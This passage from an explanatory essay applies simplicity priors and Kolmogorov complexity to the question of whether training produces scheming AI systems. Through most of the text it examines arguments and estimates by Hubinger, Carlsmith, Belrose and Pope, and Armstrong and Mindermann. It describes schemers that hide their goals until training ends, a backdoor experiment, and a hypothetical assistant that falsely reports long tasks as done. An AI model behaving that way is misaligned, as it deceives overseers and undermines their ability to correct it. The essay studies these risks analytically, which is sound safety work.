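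Their main construction is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built for any computable policy, however foolish. It uses an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior is a universal prior that puts half its weight on this environment and a much smaller weight, ε/2, on the usual mixture of environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and deviating can earn reward only if the punishing environment is not the real one, so the expected reward from deviating is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

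The agent never discovers its mistake, because while it follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI with this prior scores one third, while an agent that guesses at random scores one half.

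An observer comparing two goals that agree throughout training is in the same position, because training never provides the evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter note that making the agent explore more can alleviate its problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. For developers, exploring means putting the system in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions.

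Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference" prior, under which an agent with a fixed lifetime regards all actions as equally good. They consider the machines used in both constructions unnatural and suggest that the results can guide a search for natural ones.

### A search for natural machines

Müller had already tried to define a natural machine without relying on taste. The rigged machine with the million coin tosses needs only one bit to simulate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one. Perhaps, then, unnatural machines are those that other machines need long programs to simulate.

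Müller turned this idea into a random walk over all universal machines. After a universal machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. The walk moves to a universal machine that can be reached this way, with a coin toss deciding if both a 0 and a 1 lead to one. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over the machines with these weights would give every string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of reference machine.

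Müller proved that no such shares exist. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, .... At machine Mᵢ, the next i bits lead to the next machine in the chain unless they are all 0, which has probability 2^(−i). The chance of moving along the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. Multiplying these chances along the whole chain gives about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of following the chain forever and never returning. In a process of this kind, that makes the long-run share of every machine zero.

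Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares, but Müller showed that none of them is uniquely natural. Applying the same computable permutation of strings to the outputs of every machine in such a collection produces another collection with stable shares, which can favour different strings.

Relabelling changes how strings stand for things. In Müller's example, a description of a box of gas could list all the particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round. Reward functions leave at least as much freedom, since we could write one as a table or as code and number the possible situations in any order. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants from Kolmogorov complexity will fail because of this ambiguity.

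That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which concern one particular method. Also, a relabelling changes K by at most about the length of a program that carries it out, so only complicated relabellings can change it much. But this helps only if we can say which relabellings are complicated, which requires a reference machine.

### How far apart ordinary machines are

In practice nobody proposes a reference machine with a favoured goal built in. The best defence of the universal prior is that sensible machines assign similar complexities, an argument Kolmogorov made in 1965. He doubted that anyone could remove the constants "without explicit arbitrariness", but supposed that estimates from different reasonable versions would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* was, for practical purposes, uniquely defined.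 Experiments in which people guessed how literary texts continue had given upper estimates of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 bits per letter. At that rate a novel with more than two million letters comes to a few million bits, so a difference of a few hundred hardly matters.

We can compare this expectation with real interpreters. Tromp (2006) introduced a very small programming language in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* to put actual numbers on bounds of this kind. The language is a binary encoding of lambda calculus, in which every program consists of functions. IOCCC's *Most functional*, which describes a C program by Tromp, gives the complete encoding: 00 defines a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 refers to a variable.

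A self-interpreter is a program that runs other programs written in its own language. One for binary lambda calculus takes only 232 bits, and the programmer Justine (2022) describes a version of the language whose self-interpreter takes 170 bits. These figures suggest how many bits it takes to describe a very small language in another of about the same size, and that number is in the range Kolmogorov expected. They are not invariance constants, because no machine needs a simulator of itself.

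Other languages need longer interpreters. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, takes 893 bits of binary lambda calculus, and one for a well-equipped version of LISP takes 163,654. In the other direction, Justine's smallest interpreter for binary lambda calculus takes 383 bytes (3,064 bits) of machine code for an ordinary PC processor. These figures are all upper bounds, since somebody may find a shorter interpreter. A guarantee based on them would still hold, because a shorter interpreter only reduces the gap between two goals that the guarantee requires.

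Defenders can add that the ranking condition describes a worst case. If a change of language adds 250 bits to every goal because each program has to set up the same basic tools, the odds between goals stay the same. To reverse a ranking, the new language has to shorten one goal's program relative to the other's, and there is no obvious reason why a general-purpose language would treat "rating" very differently from "request".

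The theorem also limits how much the choice of machine can favour a goal. Since K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + s(U, V), no goal can be shorter on V than on U by more than s(U, V) bits. If we accept only machines that U can simulate in at most 300 bits, a goal that takes 1,100 bits on U will take at least 800 on any of them. This rules out the rigged machine, because its simulator has to contain the goal.

The test works well for long goals that differ greatly in complexity, but poorly for pointers. If "what the user asks" is a twenty-bit pointer into a world model, the simulator for a machine that gives it a one-bit program needs little more than those twenty bits and an instruction to check the first bit. A 300-bit limit would allow a great many such machines, each giving a one-bit program to a different goal.

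It might also let through some dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, the dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary one in about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 10 bits if ε is one thousandth. For the ordinary machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the simulator must include a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. A self-interpreter of about 200 bits can describe the machine, and "always take the same action" is a very short policy, so the total could plausibly be a few hundred bits.

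Leike and Hutter discuss requiring that the reference machine and some starting machine can each simulate the other with a short program. They object that this only moves the choice to the starting machine. If that machine is rigged, many of the machines that meet the requirement share its bias. The requirement therefore helps only if we have other reasons to accept at least one machine. Binary lambda calculus is a fair candidate, because its definition is tiny and was not written with any goal in mind. But if the simulators can be even a few hundred bits long, the choice among the remaining machines could still reverse the order of two goals whose complexities differ by 40 bits.

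### Simplicity relative to what a learner already has

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give up the search for an absolute measure. They argue that every learner needs some bias that its data can't supply, and propose a bias towards whatever is accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it already has.

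They measure how inaccessible something is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. To pass on *Hamlet*, you could send the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads the play, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if the recipient knows it or can find a copy. Each message is shorter than the one before and relies more on what the recipient already has.

In the formal version, a fixed universal machine U has an extra input tape containing the background information q, which could be a snapshot of a computer's disks and the World Wide Web. The predictor M^q assigns a data sequence x the probability that U, with access to q, prints output beginning with x when its program is generated by random coin tosses. Short programs dominate as before, but a short program can now fetch a long one from q. The choice of U therefore matters less. If another machine suits the data better and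 q contains an interpreter for it, a program needs only the interpreter's address to use that machine.

Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's complete code, and write μ_p for the predictor that it defines. Then for every data sequence x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + c.

L is a predictor's total loss, the sum over all steps of log₂(1/r), where r is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came next. A predictor that gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit at that step, and one that gives it a probability of 1 loses nothing. The left side is therefore the number of bits by which M^q's total loss exceeds its rival's.

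MI^q(p : x) is the information about the data x that the rival's code p contains and the background q doesn't. More exactly, it is the number of bits by which p shortens the shortest description of x for somebody who already has q. This term is large if p contains next year's sports results and x is a record of those results. If p contains a long list of random numbers unrelated to x, the list makes p very long but adds almost nothing to the term.

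MI^p(q : x), which reverses the roles of p and q, measures the information about the data that the background contains and p does not. It counts in favour of M^q. The constant c depends only on U. Leaving out MI^p(q : x) gives a simpler bound, in which the rival's advantage is at most MI^q(p : x) plus a constant.

The proof uses M^p, the predictor with p as its background instead of q. M^p runs random programs that can use p, and one fixed short program runs p as a predictor. So M^p gives x at least a constant fraction of the probability that μ_p gives it, and the loss of M^q exceeds the rival's by at most log₂ (M^p(x) / M^q(x)) plus a constant. Comparing both M^p and M^q with a predictor that has both p and q as background splits this logarithm into the two information terms.

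If a rival beats M^q by 500 bits, its code must contain, apart from the constant, at least 500 bits of information that q lacks about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create such information from nothing, so nobody can produce such a rival through cleverness alone.

This is a better basis for choosing a machine than naturalness, because what a learner has access to is a matter of fact that people can investigate. But the theorem concerns losses in predicting data, and two goals that imply the same behaviour in training have the same losses there, so the theorem doesn't favour either goal.

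The layout of q can also matter. One of the paper's codes for whole numbers uses 19 bits for the address 1,000 and 39 bits for the address 1,000,000. If q stores "rating" at address 1,000 and "what the user asks" at address 1,000,000, a program that fetches the first concept by address is 20 bits shorter than one that fetches the second, which gives it prior odds of about a million to one. Swapping the two addresses would reverse the odds. The paper makes a related point about the imaginary Library of Babel, which holds every possible book. Directions to a book there are generally as complex as its text, unless the librarians have singled out some books, for instance by placing *Hamlet* on an altar.

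### The observer's information and the network's

Developers and the network they train have different information, so a goal can have a short description for one and a long one for the other. Suppose a company has a confidential policy of 50,000 bits that never appeared in the training data. Its staff can refer to the policy in perhaps twenty bits, but the network has nothing to refer to and would have to acquire most of the policy's bits during training. Conversely, a network may have an internal concept for a pattern in its data that no human language has a word for, and a goal that refers to this concept would be short for the network and very long for us.

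A prior over learned goals should assign more probability to goals that training is more likely to produce. That likelihood depends on what the network has available to build goals from, so complexity should be measured from the network's vantage point. Measuring it in human vocabulary will overrate goals that are easy for people to state. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss how networks generalise, not what goals they have, but their suggestions for q also apply to goals. For an untrained network, q might contain common computing primitives, and for a pretrained one it might contain the training data or the network's weights.

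The choice of reference machine matters a lot, because a goal that takes millions of bits to specify before training may take only a short pointer once the network has a world model. We therefore need to know when in training the goal forms.

Developers still make the inference, and they can use everything they know, including a copy of the weights, but it matters which copy they use. If q contains the weights from just before the goal formed, lengths relative to q depend on what training had to work with. If q contains the final weights, a short program might be able to read the goal off them, because they already reflect whatever goal the network acquired. Finding that program would mean examining the network directly, and the developers would no longer need to rely on a prior.

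Even with the right q, M^q gives more weight to programs that are short on a universal computer with unlimited time, and gradient descent does not search for such programs. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour functions that smaller networks can also compute, but leave open whether the preference extends to short programs in general.

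## Estimates of how much candidate goals differ in length

Switching between ordinary reference machines could change which of two goals has the shorter description if their lengths differ by 40 bits, but is very unlikely to if they differ by a million. The size of the real differences therefore matters. Nobody can compute these differences, so the available figures are rough estimates, mostly from arguments about whether training is likely to produce schemers.

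### An argument that schemers can have shorter goals

Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, set out the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. The talk divides a trained system into a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Written in terms of K, the assumption is that

K(system) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimiser) + K(goal).

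Hubinger also assumes that training is so varied that a system can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. All successful systems then need about the same world model, and about the same optimiser because they have to be good at the same tasks. Those two terms cancel when we compare systems, so any difference in length comes from their goals.

A system could have the developers' objective written into it in full, in which case its program has to include every detail of that objective. It could instead have a rule for finding out what the developers want. This may be shorter, but the rule has to give the right answer in every training situation, and it can fail in the way that a duckling, which follows the first thing it sees, follows a human if it hatches in front of one. A schemer behaves well until training ends so that it can pursue its own goal later. Any long-term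 goal gives it a reason to do this, whether it wants gold coins, stamps or paperclips, so training can select whichever is simplest. As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the programs of the first two kinds of system get longer and the schemer's does not. Hubinger concludes that for a complicated enough objective the schemer is the simplest of the three.

Hubinger argues that a schemer need not be a longer program than a non-schemer, even though it has to understand the developers' objective as well as have its own. It can work out what training rewards each time it runs, which adds running time instead of program length, the trade-off behind the speed prior.

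Carlsmith is less sure that K(optimiser) is the same across systems. A schemer has to reason about the value of getting reward and about when to stop cooperating, and this reasoning may need extra parameters, especially if networks pursue goals in a messy way and don't store the goal in a separate place. If so, even a small difference in K(optimiser) would be enough to cancel a saving of a few dozen bits in the goal.

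Hubinger uses the three-part system as a simplification to make analysis possible, and doubts that real networks will look like it. The program-length argument also applies only if training reaches much the same result whichever route it takes. In the talk, Hubinger separately argues for expecting schemers if the route does matter, but that argument depends on how quickly each change improves performance, not on program length.

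### What "simpler" means for a network

Discussions of this argument often leave "simple" undefined. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, one section of *Scheming AIs*, separates several meanings.

Hubinger uses re-writing simplicity, which measures how long the code would be if we translated the network's learned algorithm into a language such as Python. This length is close to K and depends on the choice of language in the same way. Carlsmith says it is unclear whether the constant in the invariance theorem is small enough to ignore here.

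Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Nobody has defined it precisely, but it doesn't require an arbitrary choice of language, and training does have to divide a limited number of parameters among different tasks. If one part of the network needs fewer parameters, the ones it frees can be used for other work, which may increase reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that training favours simple algorithms.

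The two measures can give different results. A short program can compute the digits of π, but a network with a fixed number of layers might need a great many parameters to produce the first 10,000 of them.

Carlsmith warns against a third usage, "trivial simplicity", in which people call a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. Suppose one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, and half the residents are men. "The murderer is a man" needs one bit of evidence, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs several more. Calling the first hypothesis simpler would only repeat that it has a higher prior. Occam's razor is a substantive claim because it is about hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure, and it states that they are likelier. Somebody who believes on other grounds that most possible systems are schemers can call scheming "simple" in the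 trivial sense, but that gives no information about the length of any schemer's program.

### A million parameters for a concept

Carlsmith's first estimate concerns the cost of representing a concept such as honesty inside a network. Large language models appear to represent a huge number of human concepts, so no single one can take up much of the network. Take a model with a trillion parameters, and suppose that it devotes at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to concepts about as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each gets at most

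(0.01 × 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters.

If the simplest goal that would make a system scheme took a single parameter, a schemer with no concept of honesty would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, pointing out that a large dictionary has around 500,000 words.

The division gives an average, so honesty could need more than a million parameters if other concepts need fewer. Concepts may also share parameters, which makes it unclear how many any one of them uses. Neither problem seems likely to raise the estimate enough to make honesty a large part of a trillion-parameter model.

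The schemer can't leave out the million parameters that encode the concept of honesty, because its world model needs that concept anyway. If it could, the universal prior would favour it by odds of about 2^(1,000,000) to 1, even if each parameter counted as only one bit.

### Referring to a concept the system already has

That leaves K(goal | world model), the extra length needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point in 2023. Carlsmith thinks this extra length is probably very small, because training may be able to reuse the parameters that already represent the concept.

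Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* is arguably harder to learn, but for somebody who has learned both concepts, there is no obvious reason that pursuing it should take more parameters than pursuing pleasure. A goal can point to a concept already learned, and the length of that pointer depends on the concept's address rather than its size.

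A gap in length could return if complex concepts tended to have longer addresses. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is entry 15, while *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000 and is entry 125,355. In binary, 15 takes 4 digits and 125,355 takes 17. So even in a catalogue that lists small concepts first, one concept can be over 400 times the size of another and have an address only 13 bits longer. A catalogue that listed the most frequently used concepts first might well put "what the user asks" near the front.

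Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument probably takes its best form in this same picture. Suppose the developers' goal is entry 12,634 and "get reward in this episode" is entry 35,364. If any of the first 100 entries would work as a schemer's goal, training can save bits by using it. The two higher numbers take 14 and 16 binary digits, and 100 takes 7, so the saving is at least 7 bits over the developers' goal and 9 over the reward goal. The universal prior then favors the schemer's goal over the developers' goal by at least 128 to 1. However, plain binary numbers do not mark where they end. In the self-delimiting code that uses 19 bits for the address 1,000, entry 100 takes 13 bits and entry 12,634 takes 27. The gap is now 14 bits, which raises the odds to 16,384 to 1 even though the network has not changed.

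Carlsmith's second estimate puts a limit on such gaps. Let the world model contain 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, roughly a million billion. Each can then have its own 50-bit address, so a reasonably efficient system of addresses needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest honest goal has an address of about average length, and the schemer's goal has an address of almost no length, the difference is at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is

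50 / 10¹² = 1 / (2 × 10¹⁰),

or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The estimate allows for a large number of concepts, but it also assumes that a single entry matches the goal exactly. Hubinger's talk gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. "What this person says", "what the head of the company says" and "what this computer has recorded" might agree in most training situations and differ in a few, and a system that refers to the wrong one will sometimes lose reward. If the right goal combines ten concepts, ten 50-bit addresses take 500 bits, plus the instructions for combining them. "Paperclips over the long term" might need only two or three concepts. So the gap could be several hundred bits if the world model has no single concept for what the developers want. However, a schemer needs to predict what they want in all the same situations, and a system that does this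 well may have formed such a concept.

The gap also depends on what developers train for. If the objective is to collect gold coins during the episode, honest and scheming goals may be about equally short. Hubinger and co-authors have argued that predicting the next word is simple enough to rival the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason for worrying less about language model pretraining. Carlsmith doesn't see why next-word prediction would be much simpler than seeking reward. In the online discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter argued that if the simplicity of the prediction goal mattered so much, then collecting text by a neat rule, such as every page linked from a Reddit post with more than three upvotes, should make scheming less likely than collecting it in the untidy way companies actually do. The commenter thought this very implausible.

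### Fifty bits as a share of the network and as odds

A 50-bit difference in length between two goals is too small to guarantee that they rank in the same order on every reasonable reference machine, since even the tiny self-interpreters for binary lambda calculus are several times longer than 50 bits.

On a fixed machine, the universal prior turns the same gap into odds of

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1

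in favour of the schemer. So a difference that takes up one twenty-billionth of the network would make scheming a practical certainty. Carlsmith concludes from the first figure that the simplicity advantage of schemers is probably tiny, and a believer in a literal universal prior would conclude from the second that it is overwhelming. They can agree on every length and still disagree completely.

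The right conclusion depends on how steeply training penalises length. Suppose each additional bit multiplies a goal's chance of emerging by 2^(−λ). Then a gap of 50 bits gives odds of 2^(50λ) to 1 in favour of the shorter goal. The universal prior sets λ at 1. If λ is 0.1, the odds are 32 to 1, and if it is 0.01, they are about 1.4 to 1, which is too small a difference to matter much.

A simple model of training gives λ = 1. In this model, training draws random parameters until a network performs well, and a reference to a particular concept requires 50 parameters to have the right sign. Each would have the right sign half the time, so all 50 would be right in one draw out of 2⁵⁰. The trillion other parameters don't affect these odds, so the share of capacity that the reference takes up is irrelevant.

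Carlsmith's own explanation of why training favours simplicity supports the opposite conclusion. If training disfavours long references only because they use parameters that could have increased reward elsewhere, then the penalty depends on the share of capacity they use. Fifty parameters out of a trillion could hardly increase reward enough to matter, so λ would be close to zero.

Gradient descent can also set the 50 signs a few at a time, rather than finding them all by luck, if each correct one improves the score slightly. But then the outcome depends on the route training takes, which Hubinger's simplicity argument leaves out. Measurements of which functions networks favour are only indirect evidence about λ, since they don't measure references to goals.

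Hubinger uses a similar scale in a talk, describing developers as "some number of bits underwater", meaning that they have to push training that many bits towards honest systems to overcome its natural bias towards schemers. Something as simple as combining several models might be enough to overcome 10 bits, while 10,000 bits might require redesigning training from the beginning. Hubinger did not claim to know the number. Carlsmith's ceiling implies at most about 50 bits if λ is 1, and fewer if λ is smaller.

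### Whether counting goals says anything about training

Carlsmith's point that very many goals could motivate scheming also supports an argument that doesn't involve length. On this argument, only fairly specific goals lead to honest behaviour that earns high reward, so in that sense there are "more" schemers and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything beyond their training examples. One of their examples is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that get all the training problems right is therefore

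19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

and the fraction of those that also get at least half of the other problems right is so small that ordinary high-precision software rounds it to zero. If we gave every function the same chance, we would be sure that the network had learned nothing about addition. But it had, and networks routinely succeed at this kind of task. Nor is it that bad functions are out of reach, because other researchers have deliberately built networks that fit their training data perfectly and do no better than chance on anything else.

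Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless we have a reason not to. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as with any finite list of goals.

They also doubt that networks will have a separate place for a goal. A general optimiser that could pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that its current goal doesn't require, and a network can usually do better by specialising. If they are right, K(goal) isn't a separate term in the length of the system, and we may learn little about which system is shorter by comparing their goals.

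Hubinger replied in the comments that the essay counts the wrong things. Both sides agree that counting functions doesn't work. Hubinger proposes counting the infinite sequences of coin tosses that a universal machine could receive as input. This gives an n-bit program its usual weight of 2^(−n).

We can check this on the addition example. One short program copies its answers to all 100 million problems from the random bits that follow it. It can produce any function, but its random answers match the 992 training problems with probability 19,999^(−992), or about 2^(−14,170). A program that adds might take 1,000 bits, which gives it a weight of 2^(−1,000). The prior therefore favours addition by more than 2^(13,000) to 1. Counting programs in this way does predict that learners generalise.

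The result also helps answer Belrose and Pope's parody of simplicity arguments. They suggest that a network could be very simple outside its training set, for instance by always giving the same answer, so simplicity would also predict a failure to generalise. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to something quite different doesn't seem simple. Kolmogorov complexity supports his reply, because a program that switches has to record which problems it was trained on. If the 992 problems were chosen at random, that record alone takes about 17,900 bits.

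Hubinger then applies the same counting to goals. The simplest honest goal takes a bits. A particular scheming goal takes l + b bits, where l bits encode "pursue the following over the long term" and b bits specify what to pursue. Almost any setting of the b bits gives a goal that works, so the scheming goals have a combined weight of about 2^(−l). This exceeds the honest goal's weight of 2^(−a) if l < a, even if every scheming goal is longer than the honest one (a < l + b).

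Suppose a = 40, l = 30 and b = 20. The honest goal then takes 40 bits and each scheming goal takes 50, so each scheming goal has 1/1,024 of the honest goal's weight. But there are 2²⁰ (about a million) scheming goals, so their combined weight is 1,024 times that of the honest goal.

Suppose all 2⁵⁰ concepts in Carlsmith's 50-bit estimate have addresses of the same length, so that no schemer's goal is easier to refer to than the honest one. The original simplicity argument then gives schemers no advantage. The counting version still does, because an honest system needs one particular address and a schemer can use nearly any of them. Apart from the few bits needed to specify "over the long term", the odds are again about 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favor of schemers.

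The calculation assumes that only one honest goal fits. Another commenter objected that a world model might contain many things that correlate almost perfectly with reward, and a system could pursue any of them without scheming. Such a system would still not be exactly what the developers wanted. In the example with a = 40, 1,024 such goals of 40 bits each would make the odds even. Hubinger accepted the point, and added that he meant the model to be only as complicated as necessary to show that this kind of counting is consistent with how networks generalise.

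Belrose's main answer was that none of this applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed in advance. It does not search through programs of different lengths, and Belrose sees no reason why conclusions about universal machines should carry over. Belrose also denied that Hubinger's rule was neutral, since it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Hubinger pointed out, correctly, that the weights follow from treating each bit as a fair coin toss. But the tosses are neutral only with respect to one machine, and the rigged machines show that we can build any preference we like into the choice of machine.

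Hubinger proposes choosing a universal machine whose prior matches the way networks are known to generalise. This is sensible, but it weakens the argument. Belrose and Pope note that if we pick a language because it gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "simple" becomes another word for "likely", which is what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. To choose the machine properly, we would need to know how training treats different goals, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Success on arithmetic narrows the choice very little, because many machines would give addition a short program and could still differ by 50 bits in the lengths they assign to goals.

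### The "maximize hydrogen" test

Carlsmith proposes checking the simplicity argument by what it predicts about a schemer's goal. If training selects strongly for simple goals, produces schemers for this reason, and leads to the same result whatever path it takes, then a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal, regardless of what it was trained to do. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a system trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal, even if hydrogen had never been relevant to its tasks.

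Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, partly because he suspects that the route does matter. In most accounts of how a schemer might arise, its goal is connected with its training. For example, a system that learned to collect coins might end up wanting gold things for all time.

The claim that training makes some concepts easier to refer to would be a weak defense of the argument, because it shortens the honest goals as well. A system trained on a million episodes of collecting coins might have a very short address for "coin". But hardly anything is more relevant during training than the task and the reward for doing it, so these should be among the first concepts to get short addresses. The schemer would then lose much of its advantage.

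Hubinger's counting version spreads the probability over all the long-term goals that the b free bits can describe, rather than singling out hydrogen. The most likely outcome is therefore a schemer with some arbitrary goal. This prediction is similarly strange, because nearly all of those goals would have nothing to do with training either.

We can't easily test either prediction by watching a system, since a competent schemer would hide its goal. A method for reading goals from the network itself might make a test possible. If researchers found that schemers' goals were always close to their training tasks, that would count against a prior based on length alone and in favour of one that takes training history into account.

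### More recent views

Since that exchange, some of the discussion has moved away from program length. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) combines two influences on what a system ends up wanting. Training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to keep it, and implicit priors make some patterns likelier than others. These priors include simplicity, speed, the number of goals of each kind, the route training takes and the habits a model picks up from human text. The post also defines "motivation" broadly enough to include wanting a closing bracket to follow an opening one, so a system need not have a single long-term goal to measure.

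A commenter on the post objected to its remark that there are, in some sense, vastly more possible schemers than systems that simply pursue reward. The commenter held that a counting argument is not valid until someone connects it to the prior that neural networks really have. Another commenter questioned whether speed is a prior at all, since slow thinking presumably matters only if it reduces reward. The same question applies to parameter simplicity in Carlsmith's account, where using fewer parameters helps because the spare ones can be used to earn more reward. If training favours short references only because they increase reward, a 50-bit difference deserves little weight.

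*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the original model leaves out the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives. The system might revise them, and a prior over the goals that training produces would not cover that change.

Hubinger now trusts experiments more than this kind of theory. In the 2024 discussion, Hubinger cited an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave badly when they saw a trigger and to reason deceptively about it. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this as evidence that training does not automatically remove the extra thinking that scheming requires. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the reasoning in directly, so the result is only weak evidence about reasoning that a model develops in pursuit of some other goal.

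Hubinger judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but argues that the general problem is still open. His judgement about existing models doesn't contradict the earlier argument, which concerned systems that understand their training completely and pursue long-term goals.

Both sides of the 2024 dispute would take a counting argument more seriously if it counted settings of a network's parameters instead of programs. That would require estimating, for each candidate goal, what fraction of the settings that perform well in training produce a system with that goal. Hubinger said that nobody understands networks well enough to estimate this reliably. Without such estimates, we can't tell whether 50 bits of extra length should count for almost nothing or should mean odds of a million billion to one against the longer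 goal.

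## Theorems on inferring goals from behaviour with a simplicity prior

Carlsmith's and Hubinger's estimates compare the description lengths of goals. But developers see only behaviour, which depends on both a system's goal and how it pursues that goal. An assistant that gives a wrong answer may have wanted to give the right one and made a mistake, or it may have wanted to give a wrong one. We therefore have to use the universal prior to rank explanations that combine a goal with a way of pursuing it. The shortest such explanation may contain the wrong goal, even if we know every Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

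### Explaining behaviour by a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes.

Their framework splits an agent's policy π, which specifies its action in every situation, into a planner p and a reward function R with values between −1 and 1. The planner can be any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

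The observer in this framework already knows the whole policy, so further tests can't help. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

An observer who wants to serve the agent's interests could therefore go badly wrong. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Whatever the observer does, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which people usually avoid by favouring simple hypotheses. They try to do the same by ranking the compatible pairs by K(p, R).

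### Three short explanations for any policy

Simplicity doesn't solve the problem, because three "degenerate" pairs are always available:

- (p_π, 0): the planner ignores the reward and returns π, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The agent wants nothing.
- (p_g, R_π): the greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to the action that π takes and 0 to all others. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
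- (−p_g, −R_π): the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for all others. The agent always does what it least wants to do.

Each pair consists of a program for π and a few fixed instructions. And π itself can't be much more complex than any pair that explains it, because running the planner on the reward produces π. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

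K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits, and

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits.

A degenerate pair is therefore at most a few bits longer than the pair we would consider correct, and may be much shorter.

The correct pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the planner flips the sign of the reward before using it. Both pairs produce the same actions, just as maximising R is the same as minimising −R. The flip adds only a few bits to the description, so the prior hardly distinguishes between wanting something and wanting its opposite.

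What "a few bits" means depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these constructions never add more than c bits. They prove that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and that the opposite of any pair is within c bits of the original. Every universal machine has some finite c because each construction is a fixed program, so the assumption that matters is that c is small. This seems fair for ordinary languages, where a short loop can find the highest reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a rigged language could give the correct pair a one-bit program.

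### An assistant with two possible reports

Suppose an assistant ends every task by reporting "done" or "not done". Its reports are correct, except that it says "done" when it has failed to finish a long task. A natural explanation is that it wants to report accurately but overestimates its progress on long tasks.

The lengths here are invented. The goal of accurate reporting takes 120 bits and the planner with this bias takes 130, so the intended pair takes 250. The table gives the length of each pair in two cases. In the first, the assistant's rule of behaviour has its own 200-bit program. In the second, the shortest program for the rule takes 250 bits and runs the intended planner on the intended reward.

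| Planner | Reward | Rule takes 200 bits | Rule takes 250 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the rule | 0 everywhere | 210 | 260 |
| Greedy | 1 for following the rule | 220 | 270 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for following the rule | 225 | 275 |
| Overestimates progress on long tasks | Accurate reports | 250 | 250 |
| The same planner with the sign flipped | Inaccurate reports | 255 | 255 |

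In the first case, the universal prior favours an assistant with no goal over one with the goal of accuracy by 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. In the second case, it favours the intended pair over the indifferent one by 1,024 to 1, but over the opposite pair by only 32 to 1. The 32-to-1 margin comes entirely from the 5 bits needed to flip a sign, and another reasonable choice of universal machine could reverse it.

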